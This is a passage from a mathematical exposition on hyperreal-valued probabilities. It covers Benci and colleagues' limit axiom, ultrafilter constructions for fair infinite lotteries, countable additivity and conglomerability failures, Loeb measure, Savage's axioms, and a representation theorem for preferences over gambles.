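The limit axiom replaces countable additivity, and it has a close classical counterpart. Given Kolmogorov's other axioms, countable additivity is equivalent to the following principle: if events D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ … together cover S, then P(A) is the ordinary limit of P(A | Dₙ). The new axiom also recovers P(A) from conditional probabilities, but it uses finite sets D and the rule J. Kolmogorov's theory could not use finite sets in general, because they often have probability zero. Benci and colleagues suggest thinking of each P(A | D) as the result of an experiment and of P(A) as an extrapolation from all possible finite experiments. (What the axiom implies about sums over infinitely many events is a separate question.)

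The construction above satisfies the axioms if J sends each family to its class. Conversely, every probability on an infinite S that satisfies the axioms comes from a fine ultrafilter. For any collection of finite subsets, the family that is 1 on the collection and 0 elsewhere equals its own square, so J sends it to a number x with x² = x, which is 0 or 1. The collections with x = 1, called large, form an ultrafilter because J preserves sums and products. The ultrafilter is also fine. P({s} | D) is 0 whenever D does not contain s, so if the collection of subsets containing s were not large, J would give P({s}) = 0, contradicting regularity.

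### Unequal weights

To allow some states to be more likely than others, we can give each state s a positive real weight w(s). The term at D is then the total weight of the states in A ∩ D divided by the total weight of the states in D. The earlier arguments still apply. If each even ticket has weight 2 and each odd ticket has weight 1, the probability of an even number given the first five tickets is (2 + 2)/(1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 4/7.

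The limit axiom allows only real weights. For any two states s and t, the axiom makes r = P({s} | {s, t}) a real number, and regularity puts r strictly between 0 and 1, so the ratio P({s})/P({t}) = r/(1 − r) is also real.

If the weights have a finite sum, single states can have probabilities that are not infinitesimal. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the state in which the first head comes on toss n has weight 1/2ⁿ. Every finite subset of states has a total weight below 1, but for each real number below 1, the finite subsets whose totals exceed it form a large collection. The class W of these totals is therefore less than 1 by an infinitesimal. State n has probability (1/2ⁿ)/W, which is infinitesimally more than the classical value 1/2ⁿ.

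### Calculating the integer lottery

Fineness alone barely constrains the probability of an event like the even numbers. We can add even tickets to any finite set of tickets until at least 99% of the set is even. The collection of finite sets that are at least 99% even is therefore large under some fine ultrafilter, which gives the even numbers a probability of at least 0.99 even though every ticket has the same probability.

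To exclude this, Benci and colleagues also require the initial segments {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, … to form a large collection. A suitable ultrafilter exists because any finitely many tickets lie together in some initial segment. We can then ignore all other finite subsets, which leaves a free ultrafilter on the lengths n = 1, 2, 3, … and the hyperreals built from sequences. If aₙ is the number of members of A up to n, then

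P(A) = [a₁/1, a₂/2, a₃/3, …].

N is now ω = [1, 2, 3, …], and each ticket has probability ε = 1/ω.

For the even numbers, the sequence is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, …. Its nth term is 1/2 when n is even and 1/2 − 1/(2n) when n is odd, because a segment of odd length contains one more odd number than even numbers. If the set of even lengths is large, the even numbers have probability exactly 1/2. If the set of odd lengths is large, the even numbers have probability 1/2 − ε/2 and the odd numbers have probability 1/2 + ε/2.

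Under the stronger requirement that the segments {1, 2, …, m!} form a large collection, the multiples of k have probability exactly 1/k for every k, because k divides m! whenever m ≥ k. But no ultrafilter can make the probability of every event equal its long-run frequency, because adding ticket 1 to the set of even numbers raises its probability by ε and leaves its long-run frequency at 1/2.

If the fractions aₙ/n have an ordinary limit, that limit is the standard part of P(A). For the perfect squares the limit is 0, as it is for any finite set of tickets. But there are about √n squares up to n, so their probability is about √ε, which is infinitely many times the probability of any finite set.

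Some events have no limiting frequency. Let A consist of the numbers from k! + 1 to (k + 1)! for every even k. Up to (k + 1)!, the fraction of numbers in A is at least 1 − 1/(k + 1) if k is even and at most 1/(k + 1) if k is odd. P(A) is therefore infinitely close to 1 under some ultrafilters and to 0 under others, even among those that make the factorial segments large.

For infinitely many tosses of a fair coin, the states are infinite sequences of heads and tails, all equally likely, and the ultrafilter must meet a different requirement. For each k, we can require a large collection to consist of finite sets D such that whenever D contains a sequence, it also contains every sequence that differs from it only in the first k tosses. Exactly 1/2ᵏ of the sequences in such a set begin with k heads, so that event has its classical probability of 1/2ᵏ. The single sequence of all heads has the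 infinitesimal probability 1/N. Benci and colleagues use finite sets of this kind to obtain the classical value for every event that depends on finitely many tosses.

A fair lottery over the real numbers can't match some classical probabilities exactly. For example, given that the winner lies between 0 and √2, the classical probability that it is below 1 is 1/√2. But every term of this conditional probability is a fraction of whole numbers, so its class can't equal an irrational real number. Benci and colleagues choose an ultrafilter that makes such probabilities infinitely close to the ratio of the intervals' lengths, and exactly equal to it for intervals with rational endpoints.

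### Hyperfinite sample spaces

An older method starts from a hyperreal field and counts inside a hyperfinite set. In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used it to find the probability that a dart thrown at the interval from 0 to 1 hits a particular point. They took a hyperfinite set H of hyperreals between 0 and 1 that contains every real number in the interval, and let

P(A) = |*A ∩ H|/|H|,

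where the bars stand for the internal number of elements. Each real point has probability 1/|H|, which is a positive infinitesimal. With a suitable H, the probability of every set that has a Lebesgue measure is infinitely close to that measure.

The grid 0, 1/K, 2/K, …, 1, for an infinite hypernatural K, would not work as H because it contains no irrational real numbers, which aren't ratios of hypernaturals. The event of hitting exactly 1/√2 would therefore have probability zero. In 1975 Peter Loeb used such grids differently, taking standard parts and extending the result to a countably additive, real-valued measure. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) gives the case of the unit interval, where the grid points infinitely close to members of A have a Loeb measure equal to the Lebesgue measure of A. This method is useful for proving theorems about real-valued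 measures, but the resulting probabilities contain no infinitesimals.

The hyperreals built from sequences do not contain a suitable H. An internal set given by a sequence of finite sets can contain only real numbers that appear in at least one of those sets, and there are only countably many such numbers. We can get H by using the finite subsets D of the interval as positions, with a fine ultrafilter. Let H be the internal set whose term at position D is D. Every real number r in the interval belongs to H, because r is in D for a large collection of positions. H has N elements, and the number of elements in *A ∩ H is the class of |A ∩ D|. Dividing the second number by the first therefore gives the probability that Benci and colleagues assign to A when all points are equally likely.

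In a handbook chapter on infinitesimal probabilities, Wenmackers notes that Bernstein and Wattenberg treated only one case, but that their approach contains many of the essential ingredients of later general theories. Edward Nelson gave the first axioms for probabilities with infinitesimal values in 1987. His theory requires the set of states to be hyperfinite, so it does not apply directly to a lottery whose tickets are exactly the positive integers.

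Hyperfinite sets that contain all the real points are still in use. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) relies on them for games with infinitely many options. *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020) models a fair spinner with a hyperfinite set, chosen so that one probability function also gives sensible answers conditional on sets of length zero. One such set is the Cantor set, which is what remains of an interval after removing its middle third, then the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on forever. It has a positive, finite size under a different measure, called Hausdorff measure, that suits its fractional dimension. Given that the spinner lands in the Cantor set, the probability that it lands in the left half of the set is infinitely close to 1/2.

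### Matching a given real-valued probability

Someone who already has a real-valued probability may want to keep its values and add infinitesimals only where it gives zero to possible events. Hofweber and Schindler (2016), in *Hyperreal-Valued Probability Measures Approximating a Real-Valued Measure*, prove that this is always possible. Let μ be a countably additive, real-valued probability on some of the subsets of an infinite set S. Then some finitely additive, hyperreal-valued probability P is defined on all subsets of S and positive on every nonempty one, and P(A) is infinitely close to μ(A) whenever μ(A) is defined.

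The result was already known, but their proof is more elementary than earlier ones. It treats P(A), for every subset A, as an unknown number, and lists what these numbers must satisfy:

- they obey the first-order laws of the real numbers;
- P(S) = 1, and P(A) > 0 for every nonempty A;
- probabilities of finitely many disjoint events add up;
- |P(A) − μ(A)| < 1/n for every positive integer n and every A for which μ(A) exists.

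By the compactness theorem of logic, some number system satisfies the whole list if every finite part of the list can be satisfied. A finite part involves only finitely many events, which divide S into finitely many cells. So it is enough to give each nonempty cell a positive real number while staying within the finitely many error bounds.

For example, let μ be length on the interval from 0 to 1, and suppose a finite part of the list mentions only the events [0, 1/2] and {1/4}, with an error bound of 0.01. The three cells are the point 1/4, the rest of the left half, and the right half. Giving them 0.005, 0.4975 and 0.4975 satisfies all the conditions, since the left half then totals 0.5025, which is within 0.01 of its length. If μ has no value for some of the cells, Hofweber and Schindler group them into the smallest unions for which it does, and divide the value of each union equally among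 its cells. No assignment of real numbers satisfies the whole list, because the point 1/4 would need a positive probability below every 1/n, and only a larger field, such as a hyperreal field, contains such a number.

Some field with at most 2^|S| elements is large enough for a regular probability on S. But no single field works for every set of states. If the states are put in a well-order, each state defines an event made up of that state and all earlier ones. Regularity requires each of these events to be more probable than the ones before it, so the field must have at least as many elements as S. Benci and colleagues avoid this limit by building a new field from each set of states.

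Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Triangulating Non-Archimedean Probability*, prove a similar result for Popper functions, which are real-valued conditional probabilities that remain defined when the condition has probability zero. For every finitely additive Popper function, some regular non-Archimedean probability has conditional probabilities infinitely close to it. When a Popper function gives state *a* probability 0 conditional on {*a*, *b*}, any regular probability infinitely close to it must make *a* infinitely less likely than *b*.

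### One common scale for all states

The axioms of Benci and colleagues do not allow one state to be infinitely less likely than another. As shown above, the limit axiom makes the ratio between the probabilities of any two states a real number. Each state's probability is therefore a real multiple of one common number. In a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, this common number is infinitesimal.

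Each state's probability is also infinitesimal whenever there are uncountably many states, whatever their weights. For some n, infinitely many states must have a weight of at least 1/n, so the total weight is infinite and each state has an infinitesimal share of it. Suppose a machine stops at the point 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks a point between 0 and 1 at random. Hofweber and Schindler's theorem provides a regular probability that gives the point 0 a value infinitely close to 1/2 and every other point an infinitesimal value. No probability on these points that satisfies the limit axiom can do this.

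This excludes some preferences. Suppose an agent would rather have $1 if state t occurs than any real sum of money, however large, if state s occurs. If utility is measured in dollars, expected utility can represent this preference only if P({s})/P({t}) is infinitesimal. If the ratio is a positive real number r, any prize above 1/r dollars on s has a higher expected utility than $1 on t. The axioms also exclude a lottery in which every even ticket is infinitely more likely than every odd one.

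For finitely many states, the axioms exclude infinitesimal probabilities, because taking D to be the whole of S in the limit axiom makes every P(A) real. If the states are the six faces of a die and its edge, the edge must have a positive real probability. The axioms can't represent an agent who would refuse to risk losing $1000 if the die lands on its edge for nothing, but would accept that risk for any positive real payment, however small. They also exclude Hammond's example of two chance moves, where c has infinitesimal probability and a has a probability close to 1.

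The restriction applies only to single states, so describing the states more finely sometimes helps. If we split each face of the die into infinitely many equally weighted states, one for each exact position in which the die could come to rest, and keep the edge as a single state of the same weight, the edge has an infinitesimal probability. But the agent's opinion about the edge then depends on how we divide up the states, whereas in Savage's theory the states only describe the world and the probability represents the agent's beliefs.

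A more direct solution is to allow hyperreal weights. For example, each even ticket could have weight 1 and each odd ticket weight ε. The term at each finite subset D is then hyperreal, and repeating the ultrafilter construction with the hyperreals instead of the reals gives every event a probability in a larger field. The arguments for finite additivity and regularity still hold. This probability violates only the limit axiom's requirement that P(A | D) be real, so the restriction comes from that requirement and not from the use of ultrafilters.

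## Are the resulting probabilities countably additive?

In the integer lottery, each ticket has probability ε and the whole lottery has probability 1, so countable additivity would require ε + ε + ε + … = 1. For real numbers, a sum of infinitely many positive terms is the least upper bound of its partial sums. The partial sums here, ε, 2ε, 3ε, …, have no least upper bound in any ordered field where ε is infinitesimal. If b is an upper bound, then (n + 1)ε ≤ b for every n, so nε ≤ b − ε for every n, and b − ε is a smaller upper bound. The sum therefore has no value under this definition, and asking whether it equals 1 requires a different definition of an infinite sum.

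Participants in the older dispute about additivity take the meaning of the sum for granted. Easwaran writes in *Why Countable Additivity?* that all theorists accept additivity for finitely many events, and that Kolmogorov extended it to countable collections but not to larger ones. People often defend countable additivity by pointing out that much of orthodox probability theory depends on it.

### Why most infinite sums have no value

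In the hyperreal field built from sequences, no strictly increasing sequence x₁ < x₂ < x₃ < … has a least upper bound. Suppose u is an upper bound. The differences u − xₙ are all positive, because u ≥ xₙ₊₁ > xₙ. We saw earlier that for any sequence of hyperreals, some hyperreal is greater than every term. Let y be greater than all the numbers 1/(u − xₙ). Then 1/y is smaller than every difference u − xₙ, so u − 1/y is an upper bound smaller than u.

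The same holds in the fields built with a fine ultrafilter on the finite subsets of an infinite set S. To find a y greater than every member of a sequence x₁, x₂, …, pick distinct states s₁, s₂, … from S. If a finite subset D contains s₁, …, sₙ but not sₙ₊₁, let the term of y at D be 1 more than the largest of the terms of x₁, …, xₙ at D. Then y exceeds xₖ at every D that contains s₁, …, sₖ, and those subsets form a large collection.

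A regular probability that takes values in these fields is therefore never countably additive on an infinite set. If A₁, A₂, A₃, … are infinitely many disjoint nonempty events, regularity makes every P(Aₙ) positive, so the partial sums P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) increase strictly and have no least upper bound. Benci and colleagues give up Kolmogorov's continuity axiom because it requires such bounds.

In a field with infinitesimals, even the partial sums of an ordinary series can lack a least upper bound. Joseph Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* gives the example of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, whose partial sums are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. If ε is a positive infinitesimal, then 1, 1 − ε and 1 − 3ε are all upper bounds for these sums.

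Halpern therefore defines infinite sums differently. The numbers are power series in ε, and a sequence of them converges if the coefficient of each power converges. With this definition, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is 1 again. One of Halpern's countably additive examples gives infinitely many states the probabilities 1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2, and so on. The real parts sum to 1, and the coefficients of ε sum to 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 + … = 0. However, these limits do not always preserve order. Options worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … are all worse than an option worth 1 − ε, but an option worth their limit, 1, is better than the option worth 1 − ε.

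This definition still gives no value to ε + ε + ε + …, because the coefficients of ε in the partial sums are 1, 2, 3, …. No rule based only on the list of terms can do better, if putting a new term at the front of a list adds that term to the sum. Suppose such a rule gives ε + ε + ε + … the value x. Another ε at the front leaves the list as it was, so x + ε = x and ε = 0. (Molnar claims a countably additive nonstandard probability for Savage's acts, and what that claim amounts to also depends on the meaning of the sum.)

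### Tickets of ever smaller orders of magnitude

Some infinite sums exist in the Levi-Civita field. Unlike the hyperreals, it has no positive element smaller than every power of ε, so the powers ε, ε², ε³, … tend to 0.

Let ticket n have probability (1 − ε)ε^(n−1). The first n tickets then have the total probability

(1 − ε)(1 + ε + … + ε^(n−1)) = 1 − εⁿ.

If b is less than 1, then 1 − b exceeds some εⁿ, so b is less than the partial sum 1 − εⁿ and is not an upper bound. The least upper bound of the partial sums is therefore 1.

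For any set A of tickets, let P(A) be the sum of their probabilities. This sum is a series in whole powers of ε, so it belongs to the field. P is regular and countably additive. Given disjoint events A₁, A₂, … and any n, only finitely many of the events contain one of the first n tickets. The union of the others has probability at most εⁿ, so the partial sums eventually come within εⁿ of the probability of the whole union.

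Infinitesimal probabilities can therefore be both regular and countably additive, but in this lottery each ticket is infinitely less likely than the one before. The Levi-Civita field allows few alternatives, because a series in it has a sum only if its terms eventually fall below every positive element. Even 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … has no sum, since its terms all stay above the infinitesimal ε. A series of equal infinitesimal terms has no sum either. *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* concludes that for discrete probabilities this field offers no improvement on the real numbers.

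In an earlier theory of length for the Levi-Civita field, the complement of a measurable set need not be measurable. *On a Lebesgue-like integral over the Levi-Civita field ℛ* (2025) describes a newer measure that fixes this problem and whose measurable sets are closed under some countable unions.

Whether 1 is the least upper bound also depends on which field we use. Suppose we enlarge the Levi-Civita field by the earlier construction, which adds 1/Ω, a positive number smaller than every positive element of the old field. This doesn't change the probability of any event or the ranking of gambles whose expected values lie in the old field. But 1 − 1/Ω is now an upper bound for the partial sums, so 1 is no longer the least upper bound. Countable additivity in this sense therefore depends on the choice of field as well as the agent's preferences.

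### A grid of equally likely states

No definition of infinite sums that respects order makes a fair lottery countably additive, as the following example shows.

Suppose countably many states form a grid, with one state in column i and row j for every pair of positive integers i and j. Suppose also that every state has the same probability ε > 0, which must be infinitesimal. Let A be the event that the row number is greater than the column number, which contains exactly the states above the diagonal.

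1. Each column contains infinitely many states, so its probability is greater than nε for every whole number n. Any finite number of states therefore makes up only an infinitesimal fraction of a column's probability. The same is true of rows.
2. In column i, only the states in rows 1 to i lie outside A. The part of the column inside A has probability P(column i) − iε, which is more than 0.9·P(column i).
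3. In row j, only the states in columns 1 to j − 1 lie inside A. The part of the row outside A has probability P(row j) − (j − 1)ε, which is more than 0.9·P(row j).
4. The columns are disjoint and cover the grid, so countable additivity makes their probabilities sum to 1. Adding up the parts inside A gives P(A) > 0.9.
5. The rows are also disjoint and cover the grid. Adding up the parts outside A gives P(not A) > 0.9.
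6. But P(A) + P(not A) = 1, so P is not countably additive.

This argument works in every non-Archimedean field, whether or not an ultrafilter produced it. It also avoids the sum ε + ε + ε + …, since it adds only whole columns and whole rows, or large parts of them. It assumes that these sums exist, that multiplying every term by 0.9 multiplies the sum by 0.9, and that larger terms give a larger sum.

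Finite additivity is still possible. Choose a fine ultrafilter that makes the squares formed by the first n columns and the first n rows a large collection. A square contains n² states, so each state has probability 1/ω², and each column or row has probability ω/ω² = 1/ω. Of the n² states, n(n − 1)/2 lie above the diagonal, so

P(A) = 1/2 − 1/(2ω).

### When every possible answer favours the same side

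With this probability, P(A | column i) = (ω − i)/ω = 1 − i/ω, which is infinitely close to 1 for every i, so learning the column would make the agent almost certain of A. But P(A | row j) = (j − 1)/ω, which is infinitesimal for every j, so learning the row would make the agent almost certain that A is false. Before learning either, the agent gives A a probability close to 1/2.

De Finetti called the property that fails here conglomerability. A partition divides the states into disjoint events, called cells. P is conglomerable for a partition if, for every event A and all bounds a and b, P(A) lies between a and b whenever P(A | B) does for every cell B. Finite additivity guarantees this for finite partitions, since P(A) is then a weighted average of the conditional probabilities. Countable additivity extends the guarantee to countable partitions. On the grid, no probability with equal positive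 weights is conglomerable for both the columns and the rows, because P(A) would have to be both at least 0.9 and at most 0.1.

De Finetti's real-valued lotteries fail in the same way, but there one could blame conditioning on events with probability zero. In the grid, every column and row has positive probability and the textbook formula gives all the conditional probabilities, so regularity doesn't solve the problem.

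The ultrafilter determines which partition fails. Instead of squares, we could use finite sets that contain the lowest 4ⁿ/2ⁱ states of column i, for each i from 1 to n. Column i then has a probability infinitely close to 1/2ⁱ, and P(A) is infinitely close to 1. This value of P(A) agrees with the conditional probabilities given the columns, but P(A | row j) is still infinitesimal for every j.

Failures of conglomerability also affect what an agent can learn from evidence. Suppose a fair coin decides between two lotteries over the positive integers. If it lands heads, ticket n wins with a probability infinitely close to 1/2ⁿ, and if it lands tails, every ticket has the same infinitesimal probability ε. The agent sees the winning number but not the coin. The probability of tails given ticket n is about ε/(ε + 1/2ⁿ), which is infinitesimal for every n. So the agent gives heads a probability of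 1/2 before the draw, even though it knows that any winning number will raise that probability infinitely close to 1.

### Attractive trades that end in a loss

In the grid with squares, suppose a bet on A pays $1 if A occurs. The agent sells this bet for 60 cents, which is a good price because the expected payment is just under 50 cents. The agent then learns which column the state is in. The bet is now worth almost $1, so the agent buys it back for 90 cents. The two bets cancel out, and the agent has lost 30 cents in every state.

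The agent can incur this loss without learning anything. For each i, suppose the agent can make a conditional trade: if the state is in column i, the agent pays 90 cents for a bet on A, and otherwise nothing happens. The expected value of this trade is (1/ω)(0.1 − i/ω), which is positive. If the agent accepts all these trades along with the original sale, then in every state exactly one conditional trade takes effect, and the agent loses 30 cents overall.

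A defender of infinitesimal probabilities can reply that coherence restricts only finite combinations of trades. No finite selection of these trades guarantees a loss, because the agent keeps the 60 cents if the state lies outside A and in none of the selected columns. The agent can also see that the whole package is worth −30 cents and refuse it, while accepting any one of the trades. The crux is whether infinitely many acceptable trades must be acceptable together, and de Finetti required this only of finitely many. (A similar question arises for mixtures of infinitely many lotteries.)

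That reply works less well against the version with learning, which involves only two trades. An agent who foresees the second trade can refuse the first, but must then turn down a price above the bet's expected value only because it will learn something later. Such an agent may even pay to avoid information. Suppose the agent has to choose between 20 cents and a bet that pays $1 if A does not occur. Without learning the column, the agent takes the bet, which is worth about 50 cents. After learning the column, whichever it is, the agent takes the 20 cents, because the bet is then worth only i/ω dollars. Beforehand, the agent therefore expects to lose about 30 cents by learning the column, and would pay almost that much not to learn it.

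Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, distinguishes two kinds of paradox that arise when countable additivity fails. One is the money pump, in which attractive trades lead to a loss. The other is indifference between two acts when one is better in every state.

Infinitesimals can remove the second kind of paradox. Suppose a gamble pays 1/n dollars if ticket n wins the integer lottery. If probabilities are real-valued and every ticket has probability zero, the first k tickets add nothing to the expected value, and the gamble pays less than 1/k on the rest. This holds for every k, so the expected value is 0, and the agent is indifferent between the gamble and nothing, although the gamble is certain to pay. With infinitesimals, the expected value can be the class of the sequence whose nth term is the average payoff over the first n tickets, (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n.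 This class is a positive infinitesimal, so the agent prefers the gamble. The grid shows that money pumps are still possible.

### Adding up hyperfinitely many probabilities

Hyperfinite sums always exist because they are classes of finite sums. Let P be an internal probability on a hyperfinite set, which means that P comes from a sequence of probabilities on finite sets. Let A₁, …, A_K be an internal list of disjoint internal events, where K may be an infinite hypernatural. Hyperfinite additivity is the rule that

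P(A₁ ∪ … ∪ A_K) = P(A₁) + … + P(A_K).

Finite additivity gives this rule for lists of every ordinary finite length, and transfer extends it to lists of every hypernatural length. The rule does not apply to a list indexed by exactly the ordinary positive integers, because those integers do not form an internal set.

The earlier contradiction does not arise on a hyperfinite grid with ω columns and ω rows. Column i contributes (ω − i)/ω² to the probability of A, and these contributions sum to 1/2 − 1/(2ω) from i = 1 to i = ω. A takes up more than 0.9 of every column with a finite number, but the first k columns together have probability k/ω, which is infinitesimal for any finite k. Almost all the probability is in columns with infinite numbers, and A takes up less than 0.9 of column i once i exceeds ω/10.

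Benci and colleagues define infinite sums for ordinary sets of states. To sum real numbers u(s) over all states s in a set A, they take the sum of u(s) over A ∩ D for each finite set D of states. The sum over A is the class of this family of finite sums, and it exists even if A is uncountable. The probability of A is the total weight of A divided by the total weight of all states, as in a finite lottery.

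Suppose disjoint events Aⱼ have the union A. A finite subset D overlaps only finitely many of them, so the conditional probabilities P(Aⱼ | D) have an ordinary finite sum, namely P(A | D). The class of these sums over all D is P(A). This rule covers collections of any size, and Benci and colleagues identify it with what some philosophers have called perfect additivity. Real-valued probabilities often violate perfect additivity. For example, when a point is chosen at random from an interval, every point has probability zero but the interval has probability one.

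However, these sums depend on more than the numbers we add. The tickets 1, 2, 3, … and the tickets 2, 4, 6, … both give the list ε, ε, ε, …, but the first set has probability 1 and the second has probability about 1/2. The argument that no rule based only on the list of terms can work therefore doesn't apply to this definition. In Kolmogorov's theory, the probabilities of countably many disjoint events determine the probability of their union, but under perfect additivity we also need to know P(Aⱼ | D) for the finite subsets D. Perfect additivity also doesn't guarantee conglomerability, since the probability built from squares is perfectly additive but not conglomerable.

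### Loeb's measure

Loeb's method restores countable additivity by taking standard parts, which removes the infinitesimals. *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* notes that the method then uses Carathéodory's extension theorem to assign probabilities to events that are not internal. The theorem requires the standard parts to be countably additive whenever a countable union of internal events is itself internal.

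This requirement is easy to meet, because infinitely many disjoint nonempty internal events A₁, A₂, … never have an internal union. Suppose their union A were internal. Let Bₙ be A with A₁, …, Aₙ removed. The sets B₁, B₂, … are internal and nonempty, and each contains the next. We can construct a hyperreal that belongs to all of them. At position n, we take the largest k ≤ n for which the nth terms of B₁, …, Bₖ have a common element, and choose such an element. (If there is no such k, any number will do.) For each k, the positions n where the chosen number lies in the nth term of Bₖ form a large set, so the hyperreal belongs to Bₖ. It would then belong to A but to none of the Aₙ, which is impossible.

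Loeb's method gives every ticket in the fair lottery on {1, 2, …, ω} the probability st(ε) = 0. The resulting measure is therefore not regular, and an agent who uses it is again indifferent to a bet that loses $1000 if one particular ticket wins. The set of all ordinary tickets is a countable union of events with probability zero, so it also has probability zero. The winning ticket is therefore infinite with probability one, so this is not a fair lottery over the positive integers.

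### Countable additivity for Savage's agents

Real-valued theories of preference do not guarantee countable additivity either. Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954*, shows that the probability in Savage's model cannot be countably additive. Wakker also notes that the model needs infinitely many states, but that they may be countable. Savage's sixth postulate lets us divide the states into finitely many events, each as improbable as we like, so every single state has probability zero. If there are countably many states, countable additivity would then give the whole set probability zero instead of one. If there are uncountably many, the obstacle is that Savage treats every set of states as an event. Savage's probability can split each event into two equally likely halves, and if the continuum hypothesis is true,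 no countably additive probability defined on every set of states can do this.

The LessWrong post *Savage's axioms make dominated acts EU maxima* explains that Savage's axioms allow indifference between two acts even if one is strictly better throughout an event of positive probability. This can happen only if the acts have infinitely many outcomes, as with the gamble that pays 1/n.

One remedy is to allow fewer events, while still including all complements and countable unions, and add an axiom. Cesáreo Villegas introduced such an axiom for comparisons of probability in the 1960s, and Kenneth Arrow used a version for acts, called monotone continuity. Suppose act f is better than act g, and no state belongs to all of the events E₁ ⊇ E₂ ⊇ …. Monotone continuity requires that for large enough n, f remains better than g if we replace the outcomes of either act on Eₙ with any fixed outcome.

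Together with Savage's other axioms, monotone continuity implies countable additivity. Let A₁, A₂, … be disjoint events, and let Tₙ be the union of all of them after the nth. The events Tₙ decrease to the empty set. If their probabilities did not tend to zero, they would all be at least some real number r > 0. Savage's axioms provide an event B with probability r/2. A bet of $1 on B is better than nothing, so by monotone continuity it is better than a bet of $1 on Tₙ for large n. But Tₙ is more likely than B, a contradiction. The probabilities of Tₙ therefore tend to zero, and the partial sums P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) tend to the probability of the union.

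Monotone continuity resembles the Archimedean axiom but does not imply it. Consider an agent who uses the Levi-Civita probabilities (1 − ε)ε^(n−1) to rank gambles with bounded payoffs. If f is better than g, their expected values differ by more than some power εᵏ. If the events Eₙ shrink to the empty set, then for large n they contain none of the first k + 1 tickets, so their probability is at most ε^(k+1). Changing the payoffs on Eₙ therefore changes an expected value by at most a real multiple of ε^(k+1), which is too little to reverse the preference. This agent satisfies monotone continuity but violates the Archimedean axiom, because any positive real chance of winning a dollar on ticket 1 is better than a dollar on ticket 2.

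Fairness conflicts with monotone continuity. In the fair integer lottery, a bet on ticket 1 is better than nothing. But for every n, it is worse than a bet on all the tickets after the nth, even though those sets of tickets shrink to the empty set as n grows. An agent can therefore give up the Archimedean axiom and keep monotone continuity, but only if the agent does not treat infinitely many possible states as equally likely.

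*Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* offers another remedy, which keeps Savage's probability but adds states. Stinchcombe interprets a finitely additive probability as the "trace" of a countably additive one on a larger state space that preserves the essential structure of the decision problem. A standard way to build such a space is to add every free ultrafilter on the original states as a new state. We extend each event A by adding the ultrafilters under which A is large, and give the extended event the same probability as A. The union of infinitely many disjoint nonempty extended events is never itself an extended event, so Carathéodory's theorem applies, as it did for Loeb's measure.

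In de Finetti's version of the integer lottery, the ordinary tickets together now have probability zero and the added states have probability one. The gamble that pays 1/n on ticket n pays 0 in every added state, since 1/n is below any positive real number on a large set of tickets. The gamble is no longer better than receiving nothing in every state, so indifference is reasonable. The columns of the grid no longer cover all the states, so the infinite collection of conditional trades does not guarantee a loss. The added states are hard to interpret, however, because someone who is certain that the winning ticket has an ordinary number would have to give probability one to states in which no such ticket wins.

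## Which preferences over gambles have an expectation with infinitesimal values?

The agent who lost 30 cents on the grid of states did so only by accepting infinitely many trades, since no finite selection of them was a sure loss. If preferences over gambles are complete and no finite combination of acceptable exchanges does harm, then some linear expectation represents them, provided its values can be infinitesimal. This has a short proof using an ultrafilter.

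### A coin that is almost fair

Suppose utility is measured in dollars, and an agent thinks a coin is very slightly biased towards heads. Offered a choice between $1 if the coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, the agent takes heads. But the bias is so slight that any increase in the prize for tails, even a millionth of a cent, makes the agent switch to tails.

No real probability p of heads fits these choices. The first choice requires p > 1/2. The others require (1 + r)(1 − p) > p for every positive real r, so p < (1 + r)/(2 + r). As r approaches 0, this bound falls towards 1/2, so p can be at most 1/2.

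Now let heads have probability 1/2 + δ, where δ is a positive infinitesimal. A bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 1/2 + δ. A bet that pays 1 + r dollars on tails is worth (1 + r)(1/2 − δ), which exceeds the value of the heads bet by r/2 − (2 + r)δ. This difference is positive for every positive real r but equals −2δ when r = 0, as required.

Let h be the gamble that wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose an agent prefers h to nothing, but prefers any sure gain, however small, to h. Then h has no price in de Finetti's sense. Probabilities that satisfy the axioms of Benci and colleagues can't represent these preferences either, because the axioms allow only real probabilities when there are finitely many states.

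### The theorem

A linear space of gambles contains the sum of any two of its members and every real multiple of each. We assume that the space also contains the sure gain, which pays 1 in every state. The theorem concerns preferences on such a space that meet four conditions.

1. The preference is complete and transitive.
2. Sums: f is at least as good as g exactly when f + k is at least as good as g + k, for every gamble k in the space.
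3. Scaling: if f is at least as good as g, then cf is at least as good as cg for every positive real c.
4. Dominance: if f weakly dominates g, then f is better than g.

An expectation E gives each gamble a value in some ordered field that contains the real numbers. It gives the sure gain the value 1, it satisfies E(rf + sg) = rE(f) + sE(g) for all real r and s, and it makes E(f) > E(g) whenever f weakly dominates g. E represents a preference if f is at least as good as g exactly when E(f) ≥ E(g). By the theorem, a preference meets the four conditions if and only if some expectation represents it.

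If we rank gambles by an expectation E, the ranking is complete and transitive because the field is ordered, and the other conditions follow from the properties of E. Conversely, any ranking that meets all these conditions can be represented by an expectation, even without de Finetti's prices, if the expectation may take infinitesimal or infinite values.

Pedersen and Alexander prove the theorem for several kinds of dominance. One is uniform dominance, in which f pays more than g in every state by at least some fixed positive real number. If condition 4 covers only uniform dominance, the theorem also applies to de Finetti's agents, who may be indifferent between a lottery ticket and nothing.

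### The ultrafilter proof

The condition on sums implies that f is at least as good as g exactly when f − g is at least as good as nothing. So we only need an expectation that is positive for gambles better than nothing, negative for gambles worse than nothing, and zero for the rest.

A gamble is null if we are indifferent between it and a gamble that always pays 0. Sums and real multiples of null gambles are also null, so we can treat two gambles as equal when their difference is null, and addition and scaling remain well defined.

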